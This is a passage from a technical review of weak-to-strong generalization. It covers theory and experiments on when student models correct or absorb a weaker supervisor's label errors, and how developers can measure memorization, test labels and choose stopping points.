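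The training losses suggest why. With the random errors, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones when training was stopped early, so BERT had learned the task without fitting the wrong labels. With the keyword labels, the losses overlapped much more, so BERT was fitting right and wrong labels at similar rates. This comparison is less controlled than the one on CIFAR-10, because the two kinds of error came from different datasets. The English set had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set had 2,045, so some of the larger drop may come from the shortage of data.

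### When a student can correct predictable errors

Students sometimes correct errors that follow a rule. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a condition under which this happens. The supervisor is deterministic, so none of its errors are random. It mislabels a share α of the inputs in each true class, and α must be below half. Every input has neighbors, which are inputs with the same correct answer, such as paraphrases of the same sentence.

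The condition, called expansion, applies to every large enough group of correctly labeled inputs that a student might get right. If the group makes up a share s of the correctly labeled inputs in the class, its neighbors must include more than a share c × s of the wrongly labeled inputs. The value of c is close to 0 when the wrongly labeled inputs sit apart from the correctly labeled ones and close to 1 when the two are thoroughly mixed.

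Now suppose that the student gives each input the same answer as its neighbors. If it is right on a share s of the correctly labeled inputs, it must also be right on more than c × s of the wrongly labeled ones, because its answers carry over. Its true error rate on the class is then less than

(1 − α)(1 − s) + α(1 − cs)

With α = 0.2, s = 0.95 and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.088, less than half the supervisor's error rate of 0.2. With c = 0 it comes to 0.24, which is above the supervisor's error rate and so doesn't guarantee any correction. When c is high, the student can't fit a wrong label without also giving wrong answers to the correctly labeled inputs nearby, which would raise its training loss.

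Real students are not perfectly consistent. The theorem of Lang and colleagues therefore includes the share r of inputs on which the student disagrees with some neighbor. If D is the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and both D and r are small enough, then

true error rate ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr/(1 − 2α)

They also prove a version for students that agree with most neighbors rather than all of them.

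Lang and colleagues checked the condition on real data, using a crude supervisor for movie reviews. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model, and the neighbors were machine-written paraphrases.

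| True class of review | Estimated c | Supervisor's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected its supervisor's errors on the class with high expansion but not on the other class. Two classes are weak evidence, and the estimate of c comes from a heuristic search. Still, the example shows that the student matters as much as the data, because a student that only counts words can fit every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and then it corrects none of the supervisor's errors.

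A follow-up, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), traces expansion to inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a harder one. The student learns the harder pattern from these inputs and can then apply it where the easy pattern is missing or misleading.

### A supervisor that always prefers the longer answer

Suppose a supervisor compares pairs of chatbot replies and always picks the longer one, which is better in 70% of pairs. It is wrong whenever the shorter reply is better.

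One such pair might have a short correct reply and a long muddled one. Slightly rewording either reply leaves the short one shorter, so nearly all the pair's neighbors have the same wrong label. Only pairs whose replies are almost equal in length have neighbors with correct labels. Therefore c is close to zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect any correction.

Widening the definition of neighbors doesn't help the student. If pairs that differ only in padding count as neighbors, the mislabeled pair has correctly labeled neighbors, in which padding has made the good reply the longer one. But the theorem now requires the student to give the same answer before and after the padding, and these labels train it to change its answer. Always picking the longer reply fits every label, and a language model can easily represent length. A pretrained student may judge quality early in training,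 but with enough data it should end up at 70% accuracy and a PGR of about 0.

The outlook is much better if the supervisor wrongly prefers the longer reply only sometimes. If it does so in a random fifth of the pairs where the shorter reply is better, the other four fifths have correct labels, and each mislabeled pair resembles many correctly labeled ones. The student can then learn to prefer good short replies. If the supervisor makes the mistake in more than half of those pairs, most of their labels are wrong and the student learns the mistake. In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and students fitted those errors much faster than they fitted a weak model's errors.

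### Spurious correlations

Length in this example is a spurious correlation, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without making it right. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how such features affect a student that learns from a weaker supervisor. In Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, 95% of the training images show water birds against water or land birds against land. A supervisor that relies on the background will get many of the other 5% wrong.

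Their theory covers linear models that train on squared error. Let a be the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data, b their share in the inputs that the student trains on, and t their share in the test data. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of labels, the spurious correlation adds these amounts to their errors:

supervisor: K(t − a)²

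student: K(b − a)²

where K is larger when the exceptions are easier to tell apart from the other inputs. When b equals a, the student avoids this extra error entirely. But if a is 0.4, b is 0.1 and t is 0.5, the supervisor's extra error is 0.01K and the student's is 0.09K. If K is large enough, the student is then worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

In experiments on each of four image datasets, making the student's data more balanced increased its gain when the supervisor had trained on balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had trained on the original skewed data. So adding rare cases, a standard remedy for biased data, can reduce the student's gain. A plausible explanation is that a balanced set contains more of the inputs that a supervisor trained on skewed data mislabels.

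Liu, Dong and Lei retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The results are probably optimistic, because the students were linear classifiers on frozen features and the theory assumes that the supervisor errs only because its labels were few and noisy. With unlimited data, that supervisor would stop relying on the background, whereas one that rates longer answers higher would keep doing so.

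### Mistakes that the student already makes

Some errors are easy for a student to learn because it would make them anyway. If both models learned the same misconception in pretraining, the supervisor's wrong label reinforces what the student already predicts, and the student has no correct knowledge for training to bring out.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the supervisor's and student's mistakes were before training, correcting for the agreement expected by chance. It tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The more similar the mistakes, the less the student gained from the supervisor's labels, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, since a student far ahead of its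 supervisor has more room to differ from it. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In its most striking case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

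Combining several models as supervisors therefore helps less than combining several people did on CIFAR-10. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

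Choosing a supervisor from a different model family doesn't help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its activations. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

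p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both shares at 20%, the first term is 4% and the second is 16% times ρ, so even uncorrelated models would share many mistakes. In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The individual models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their diversity.

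### Testing a supervisor's labels

A developer can look for predictable errors before training the student:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the student will train on, and have experts check the supervisor's labels carefully.
2. Mark each label as right or wrong.
3. Run the sample through the pretrained student, before it has seen any of the supervisor's labels, and record its activations.
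4. Train a simple classifier, such as a regularized logistic regression, to predict from those activations whether the label is wrong.
5. Score the classifier on checked items that it did not train on.

The activations should come from the student itself, because the test is for whether this particular model can predict the errors. If the developer keeps the checked sample out of the student's training data, the sample can also later serve as a trusted set for measuring the student's accuracy.

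A convenient score is AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The uncertainty in the score depends mainly on the number of wrong labels in the sample. The standard error of a chance-level score is about 0.03 with 100 wrong labels among 1,000, but about 0.07 with 20 among 200, so a score of 0.6 in the smaller sample could easily be luck.

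Several flaws in the setup can inflate the score. Similar items, such as invoices from one customer, should all go in either the training set or the test set. The classifier should also not get the supervisor's label as input, because it could then find errors by working out the true answer and comparing it with the label. A high score would then show that the student can do the task, but not that the errors follow a pattern. Error rates may also differ between classes. If a supervisor mislabels a random 30% of fraudulent invoices but only 5% of genuine ones, a classifier that only recognizes fraud will score well above 0.5, even though the errors are random within each class. Scoring each true class separately avoids this.

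Even when the classifier scores high, the student may not learn the errors. That depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones for some kind of input. The two supervisors below each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 labels, and the classifier identifies the riskier group perfectly for both.

| Where the mistakes are | AUROC | Error rate in the riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| 90 among 500 handwritten invoices, 10 among 500 printed ones | 0.72 | 18% |
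| 40 among 50 invoices from one vendor, 60 among 950 others | 0.69 | 80% |

The first supervisor has the higher score but is less dangerous, because most handwritten invoices still have the correct label. The second will teach the student to misjudge one vendor's invoices. The developer should therefore also count the wrong labels among the held-out items with the highest predicted risk. If more than half are wrong, the student will probably imitate those errors. Stopping early is unlikely to prevent this, and better labels for that group would help more.

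A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence, because a linear classifier that has seen 100 errors may miss a pattern that the student would find by fine-tuning on thousands. The developer can also ask a human supervisor to label some inputs a second time, since a misconception usually produces the same error again and a slip rarely does.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues tried parts of this procedure. They sorted the photographs of each true class into five clusters, using the features of a network trained on correct labels, and compared the workers' errors across clusters. These errors varied far more between clusters than synthetic errors did (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). The comparison shows that human errors depend on the input, but it used correct labels for the whole training set and doesn't measure how well a model could predict individual mistakes.

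Gorbett and colleagues came closest to the classifier step. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of two models to find false claims that both had accepted. It reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on held-out claims and beat versions trained on shuffled labels in all but one case. On datasets it had not trained on, the score fell to 0.64–0.66, which is a good reason to draw the checked sample from the student's own training inputs. But the test has the weakness described above. Both models had accepted every claim, so the classifier could succeed just by detecting which claims were false. A classifier trained directly on truth did better, at 0.90.

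None of these studies then trained a student on the faulty labels to check whether the classifier's score predicted which errors the student would learn. The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues did predict the student's gain in advance, but it gives only one number per task, so a developer can't use it to identify which labels to fix.

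## Measuring how many mistakes the model has absorbed

A developer with a trusted set can directly estimate how many of a supervisor's mistakes a particular student has absorbed, which can't be determined just from knowing that the mistakes are predictable. Without a trusted set, the developer has to use measurements that need stronger assumptions, and can answer only narrower questions with them.

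### Agreement on the supervisor's errors

The obvious statistic is how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer on inputs that the student did not train on. On its own it can mislead. Suppose a trusted set has 500 items with two possible answers, and the supervisor is wrong on 100 of them. These two students agree with the supervisor equally often:

| Student | Agreement on the 400 items the supervisor got right | Agreement on the 100 it got wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
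|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects most errors | 95% | 40% | 84% | 88% |
| Repeats most errors | 85% | 80% | 84% | 72% |

The developer should compute the student's agreement with the supervisor separately for the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. Low agreement on the items it got right means the student has failed to learn part of the task, and high agreement on the items it got wrong means the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes. If there are more than two possible answers, the student agrees with a mistake only when it gives the same wrong answer.

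Overall agreement does set a minimum. If it exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must repeat at least this share of the errors:

(agreement − supervisor's accuracy) / (1 − supervisor's accuracy)

For both students in the table, that is (0.84 − 0.80) / 0.20, or 20%. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, students trained with plain fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they repeated some of the errors.

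### Errors the student would make anyway

A student can repeat a supervisor's error without having learned it from the supervisor, because different models often make the same mistakes. A student and supervisor of the same size may make nearly identical mistakes even when both train on correct labels. The results reported from the 2023 experiments include how often students agreed with supervisors' errors, but not how often the same models did so after training on correct labels. The agreement figures therefore combine errors that students learned from their supervisors with errors they would have made anyway.

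To measure that baseline, the developer trains a second copy of the student on correct labels for the same inputs and counts how many of the supervisor's errors it makes. The developer then subtracts that count from the count for the student trained on the supervisor's labels. If the second copy makes 25 of the 100 errors and the first makes 40, the supervisor's labels account for the extra 15.

With only 100 errors in the trusted set, these figures are imprecise. The standard error of the 40% is

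√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049

or about 5 points. The other 400 items don't reduce it. The uncertainty in the 15-point difference also depends on how far the two students' mistakes overlap, because both answered the same items. Suppose they share 20 mistakes, so that 20 belong only to the student trained on the supervisor's labels and 5 only to the other. The standard error of the difference is then

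√((0.20 + 0.05 − 0.15²) / 100) = 0.048

again about 5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 24 points, which is enough to detect imitation but not to measure it closely. Halving the interval would take about 2,000 trusted items. Repeating both training runs with different random seeds is also worthwhile, because this calculation leaves out the variation between runs.

The baseline also offsets the effect of mistakes in the trusted set. If 2% of the trusted labels are wrong, some of the supervisor's correct answers will look like errors, and a student that gives the same correct answers will seem to repeat those errors. In this example, the measured agreement would rise from 40% to about 44%, but the baseline would rise by a similar amount, so the difference would hardly change.

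A developer with correct labels for all the training inputs wouldn't need the supervisor, so in practice the baseline has to come from a substitute, such as the pretrained student answering from a prompt or a copy fine-tuned on a small number of checked labels. The substitute will usually be less accurate than a student trained on a full set of correct labels. It will probably make more of the same errors as the supervisor without having learned them from it, which makes the estimate of imitation too low.

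### Separating memorization from imitation

Agreement on new inputs can't reveal memorization, because the student has never seen their labels. For that, the developer must also check a sample of the training labels and compute the memorized fraction. Suppose it is 70%:

| Student and inputs | Share of supervisor's errors repeated |
|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels, new inputs | 25% |
| Trained on supervisor's labels, new inputs | 40% |
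| Trained on supervisor's labels, its own training inputs | 70% |

The 15-point difference between the first two rows comes from imitation, and the 30-point difference between the last two comes from memorization. The 30-point difference approximates the average of Feldman's memorization score over the mislabeled examples, using new inputs of the same kind in place of examples left out of training. It takes far fewer training runs than the exact score, but gives only an average.

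If the developer has checked only training labels, the chance correction to the memorized fraction can remove part of the agreement that doesn't come from memorization. To calculate the chance level, Baygorrea and Gomes let c(y, k) be the share of training examples of true class y that the student classifies as k. Then

chance = average of c(true class, wrong label) over the mislabeled examples

The correction matters most when errors concentrate on one wrong label, but it can also be too large in that case. Suppose a supervisor labels 40% of all threes as fours, and the student has memorized half of these labels but classifies every other three correctly. M is 0.5. The student calls 20% of all threes fours, so the chance level c is 0.2 and the corrected value is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375. This is too low because the chance level includes the memorized errors. Computing c from correctly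 labeled examples alone excludes them, which gives a chance level of 0 and a corrected value of 0.5. The two ways of computing c give nearly the same result when errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits.

Baygorrea and Gomes's other measure is how strongly the student's outputs depend on the wrong labels. It needs no chance correction when errors are random. In their runs it gave much the same results as the corrected memorized fraction, which is easier to compute and explain.

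### Disagreement without trusted labels

Without trusted labels, a developer can still measure how far the student's outputs differ from the supervisor's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions this distance, which they call misfit, is a lower bound on the student's improvement. For a task with numerical answers and average squared error,

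student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof is geometric. Training selects the function closest to the supervisor from all the functions the student can represent. Suppose these functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set, and that the set contains the truth. Then the lines from the selected function to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the misfit (the squared distance from student to supervisor) plus the student's error (the squared distance from student to truth).

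When the student trains only a linear layer on fixed features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the improvement equals the misfit. The misfit is then the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, as in Li and Cai's analysis. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on simulated data, the improvement closely matched the misfit.

The bound has several conditions, and each of them can fail in practice:

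- The student must be able to represent the truth. Otherwise it may disagree with the supervisor because it is worse. Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in their simulations, so that the better one supervised, and misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same reversal occurred without a swap when they gave the larger model too little pretraining data to learn good features.
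- The set of functions must be convex. This holds for training a final linear layer, but generally not for fine-tuning all the weights of a network.
- Training must reach the best fit to the supervisor over the whole population of inputs. A student that stops early may disagree with the supervisor simply because it hasn't finished learning. One that has memorized its training labels has no misfit on them, so the developer should measure misfit on new inputs.

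A second theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. One shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. These terms can matter. On a dataset of molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues trained eight students, each on labels from a supervisor of a different size. Each student's error exceeded its supervisor's error minus misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of 1.07 to 1.24. Supervisor error minus misfit still identified the best student. But calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, and anyone with the labels for that could measure the students directly.

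For classification, which needs a different version, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) proved a similar bound for cross-entropy in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. It applies to a student that minimizes KL(student‖supervisor), whereas ordinary training minimizes KL(supervisor‖student). Their practical recipe also combines many output layers, such as 100, to make the set of functions nearly convex. The supervisor's probabilities must be strictly between 0 and 1, because a label that gives any class a probability of 0 can make KL(student‖supervisor) infinite.

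Lower cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident, so its average loss is 0.93. A student that gives the same answers with 80% confidence makes the same mistakes, but its average loss is 0.50.

For accuracy on a task with two answers, there is an exact relation that needs a few labels but no assumptions about training. Wherever the student and the supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share D of items, and the student is right in a share q of those disagreements, then

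student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = D(2q − 1)

In the first table, the student that corrects most errors disagrees with its supervisor on 80 of 500 items and is right on 60 of them. So D is 0.16, q is 0.75, and the gain is 8 points. Experts need to check only the 80 disagreements to calculate this gain. They would not learn how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats, because those are among the 420 items where the two agree.

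### Tracking memorization with random labels

Another approach tests how easily the student learns labels that are certain to be meaningless. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a deer labeled "cat". An image classifier trained on correct labels needed 99 training steps on the photograph to learn the wrong label, while a copy trained on a dataset with 50% label noise needed only two.

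Their measure, susceptibility, is a cheaper version of this test:

1. Take a batch of inputs and give each one a random label.
2. At regular points during training, copy the student and record its loss on this batch.
3. Train the copy on the batch for one step and record the loss again.
4. Discard the copy and continue the original training.

Susceptibility is the average fall in loss over all the checks so far. Across many image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, it had a correlation of 0.88 with how closely the models fit the wrong training labels. Forouzesh and colleagues selected models that combined low susceptibility with high accuracy on the faulty training labels. These models averaged 76.2% accuracy on test images, compared with 77.9% for models selected with knowledge of which labels were wrong.

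This is a useful way to compare training runs, but it doesn't estimate how many mistakes a student has absorbed. The size of the fall depends on the learning rate, so a value means little by itself. Susceptibility may also miss imitation. A student that has learned to prefer longer replies has learned a rule that many examples support, and it could resist random labels as firmly as one that has learned the task. Forouzesh and colleagues report that their selection method also works with human errors, including the relabeled CIFAR-10 photographs. Those errors are partly predictable, but the test doesn't separate the predictable errors from the rest.

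A more recent method tests for memorization in the student's features. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it. Only this extra layer learned from the random labels, so it could succeed only if the network's features already identified individual images. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training. Its accuracy began to rise at around epoch 20, shortly before training and test accuracy diverged.

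A high score means that the features contain enough detail about individual examples to make memorization easy. It doesn't mean that a student has absorbed mistakes, because the ImageNet model was trained on the dataset's ordinary labels. Such features aren't always harmful. When Becker and colleagues penalized the network for them, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100.

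Baygorrea and Gomes tried a signal that needs no extra training, based on the shape of the student's output probabilities. It is low when the student is either completely unsure or completely certain, and higher in between. With uniform random errors in up to 40% of labels, it peaked before memorization began. At higher error rates it peaked during memorization, and when every wrong label was the next digit up, it peaked within the first two epochs. The signal appears to track the student's general confidence more than how many mistakes it has absorbed.

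### Correct answers inside a model that gives wrong ones

All these measurements concern what a student outputs or how easily it memorizes, but a student that outputs a memorized wrong answer may still compute the correct one internally. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks.

One task was adding two four-digit numbers. The training set had 40,000 sums, and in the main experiment 5% had a random wrong answer that differed from the true one in every digit. A four-layer network trained for 12,000 steps, or about 600 epochs. The other task was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" An eight-layer network read statements of the individual facts, such as who Adam's mentor is, and had to combine two of them. Some of the 6,400 training questions had a random wrong person as the answer.

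In both tasks, the analysis focused on the first token of the answer, which for a sum is its first digit. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct digit for almost all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After about step 5,000, it began to switch to the memorized digits. By the end, it reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and was still almost perfect on new sums. The two-hop network followed the same sequence, but its accuracy on the mislabeled questions never reached 100% before the switch.

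Du and colleagues then examined the trained addition network with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. On the mislabeled sums, the layer 2 activations gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time, compared with about 22% for always guessing the most common first digit. They gave the memorized digit about 10% of the time. In the final layer, the correct digit appeared close to 0% of the time and the memorized digit close to 100%, so the network had partly computed the correct answer and then replaced it.

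A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a layer's activations. A probe on layer 5 recovered the correct person for over 30% of the mislabeled two-hop questions, compared with 5% by chance. The addition result also held for a larger network trained from scratch with the architecture of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The network also uses the correct computation to produce the memorized answer. To work out the answer to the question about Adam, it must first identify his mentor. It could recall a memorized answer without this step, by linking the wording of the question directly to the wrong name. But when Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the activations, the memorized answers became much less likely too. The effect was smaller than on new questions, which suggests that the network uses several cues to recall a memorized answer.

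The addition network memorized wrong labels through small exceptions in existing neurons. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7564 but was labeled 6108, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterward. Its behavior barely changed for most other sums. Replacing the activations of such neurons with those from step 1,000 removed much of the memorization and had little effect on new sums.

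This helps explain why memorizing a few random errors can do so little harm on new inputs. The experiments used error rates of only 2% to 10%, and none of the errors were predictable. They also excluded pretraining and written reasoning steps, so fine-tuned language models may behave differently. If a supervisor's mistake follows a rule, a network trained from scratch may learn that rule instead of the correct one, leaving no correct answer to recover. A pretrained student might still have the correct answer, but these experiments don't test that.

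### Probes on hidden layers

Image classifiers can also contain better information than their outputs suggest, even at much higher error rates. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) randomized between 20% and 100% of the training labels and trained several networks until they fit nearly all the labels or reached 500 epochs. They built a probe for each hidden layer from the same faulty labels. For each class, the probe finds the main directions in the activations of the examples with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions are closest to the image's activations.

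With one exception, a probe on at least one layer was more accurate on test images than the network. In the best case for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probe was more than twice as accurate as the network. Probes built from the true labels were usually even more accurate, and in the best case were more than three times as accurate as the network.

This is probably because each class's main directions reflect what most of its examples share. A few mislabeled images hardly change them, and the probe doesn't fit those images individually. A standard logistic regression probe, which is trained to fit every label, often lost accuracy along with the network.

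A follow-up by the same researchers, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), tracked the probes' accuracy through training. It usually rose with the network's accuracy to an early peak, then fell less steeply than the network's did. But the probes were also well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. In ResNet-18, at high error rates, probes on the early layers of the untrained network beat the best accuracy the network reached in training. In several other cases with 60% or 80% of labels randomized, the best probe did better on the untrained network than on the trained one. Some of the "hidden" accuracy therefore comes from the images and the error-resistant probe rather than from knowledge that the network gained and then suppressed.

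### Repairing a model trained too long

The follow-up also tested a repair that replaces the weights of the network's final layer with the directions from a simpler probe, which has one direction per class. In most of the networks, making this replacement late in training raised test accuracy without further training or correct labels. The share of training labels that the repaired networks matched typically settled near the share that were correct, as one would expect if the replacement removed most of the memorized errors. The repair did not work well for ResNet-18, whose later layers held no better information than its output, and it made that network worse at low error rates. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers.

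The benefit of the repair often faded if training continued on the same faulty labels. Each test was a single run, with the replacement made at epoch 40 and training continued for 60 more epochs. Some networks kept most of the gain at low and moderate error rates, while others soon lost it. One ended up worse than it would have been without the repair.

A developer who has trained a student too long should therefore go back to an earlier checkpoint if one exists. Replacing neurons in the addition network also required such a checkpoint. If none exists, the developer can try refitting the final layer, preferably with some correct labels, before retraining from scratch, since refitting takes little compute. The developer should not train further on the original labels until someone has corrected or removed the worst of them.

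Refitting with the supervisor's own labels works only if the correct label is the most common one for each kind of input. If the supervisor approved every invoice from one vendor, those invoices help define the "genuine" class, and the new final layer will probably approve them too. Correct labels for that vendor's invoices could fix this, provided the student's features still separate its fraudulent invoices from its genuine ones.

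The developer can test any repair by measuring how often the model agrees with the supervisor's errors before and after it. A successful repair lowers that rate while leaving agreement with the supervisor's correct answers about the same. If the developer used some of the trusted items to choose a layer or a checkpoint, the test needs different items, because the chosen version will look better than it is on the items used to choose it.

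## Deciding when to stop training

Among the checkpoints a developer saves during training, the earliest may not have learned the task yet, and the latest may have learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. Picking a good one in between takes almost no extra compute, but it usually requires some correct labels. How much it helps depends on the kind of mistakes and the amount of data.

### Why an early stop can filter out errors

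*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect with networks simple enough to analyze exactly. The supervisor and the student each have one hidden layer of fixed random units, and training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has few hidden units and the best possible output weights for the true labels. The student has far more hidden units, starts with output weights of zero, and trains on the supervisor's outputs with squared error.

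Any function that these networks compute is a sum of basic patterns, or directions. Each direction has a strength, λ, which depends on how much the student's hidden units vary along it. Gradient descent fits the strong directions first. After training for a time t, the student has reproduced the fraction

1 − exp(−λt)

of whatever the supervisor's outputs contain in a direction of strength λ. At t = 5, it has reproduced 99% in a direction with λ = 1 but only 5% in a direction with λ = 0.01. It would have to train until about t = 460 to reach 99% in the weaker direction.

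In this model, the truth lies in the strong directions. The supervisor's few random units don't line up with those directions, so when it fits the truth, it also adds small errors in many weak directions. A student that stops training at the right time has learned the truth and hardly any of the errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student copies the supervisor exactly.

A small example shows how much depends on where the error lies. Suppose the truth has size 1 in a direction with λ = 1, and the supervisor's outputs contain the truth plus an error of size 0.5 in some other direction, of strength λₑ. The supervisor's squared error is then 0.25, and the student's at time t is

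exp(−2t) + 0.25(1 − exp(−λₑt))²

The first term is the part of the truth the student has not yet learned, and the second is the part of the error it has already copied.

| Training time t | Student's error if λₑ = 0.01 | Student's error if λₑ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.250 |
| 500 | 0.247 | 0.250 |

When the supervisor's error lies in the weak direction, stopping at any time between t = 2 and t = 50 removes more than 80% of it, so the developer doesn't need to choose the time precisely. When the error lies in a direction as strong as the truth, even the best stopping time, about t = 1.6, only reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.20. Random errors mostly scatter over many weak directions, but a language model's preference for longer replies probably lies in a strong one.

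### Limits on what stopping can achieve

The gain in this model can be large. Medvedev and colleagues measure error on a scale where a model that always outputs zero scores 1. With linear units, they prove that the student's error can shrink roughly as the square of the supervisor's, so PGR can come arbitrarily close to 1. With the ReLU units common in real networks, they obtain an exponent of 1.49 under an additional assumption about the features, though their simulations suggest the true exponent is about 1.85.

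They also prove that no stopping time can beat the square. If L is the supervisor's error, then

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

A limit still applies when a developer trains a chain of students, each on the outputs of the one before. Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker limit for such chains, (1 − √(1 − L))², which holds for any number of students.

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible error for one student | Limit for a chain of students |
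|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A supervisor can therefore produce a far better student if it is good, but not if it has barely learned the task. The proof for a single student uses one property of the training, which is that neither model could fit its own training labels better by scaling all its outputs toward zero. This property holds for any fixed features, including pretrained ones, as long as the output weights start at zero.

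These limits don't apply to a student that starts from pretrained output weights, which may already be close to the right answer. Fine-tuned language models usually start this way, but they may still need early stopping, as the simulated student of Yao and colleagues did.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes the same kind of model at every stopping time and for more complicated tasks. Its formulas rely on an approximation that the paper does not prove for ReLU networks, though it closely matches the paper's simulations. If the supervisor is large enough to learn every part of the task, a range of stopping times gives a large improvement. But the best time depends on the task, and one task can need two different times.

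One example is a task that combines a simple main pattern with a small, more complex one. Each pattern alone would allow the full quadratic improvement. In the combination, the student learns the complex pattern at the same time as it copies the supervisor's errors on the simple one, so its error can fall only to about the 5/3 power of the supervisor's. In a second example, the supervisor is too small to represent the complex pattern. Early stopping can keep the student from copying errors that the supervisor added, but the labels contain almost no information about the missing pattern, so no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor.

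### When fitting every label is harmless

Medvedev and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of labeled inputs, so in their analysis a student that trains for too long always ends up copying its supervisor. With limited data, it may not. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that the number of labels alone can produce a student that beats its supervisor, and that in one regime this happens only when the number falls within a bounded interval.

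*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies how the amount of data changes the effect of long training. Each artificial input has three patches in random order, two with signals that reveal the class and one with random noise. An easy signal is a fixed pattern for each class. A hard signal is also a pattern for each class, but its sign is sometimes reversed. In the experiments, 40% of inputs contain only easy signals, 30% only hard ones, and 30% one of each.

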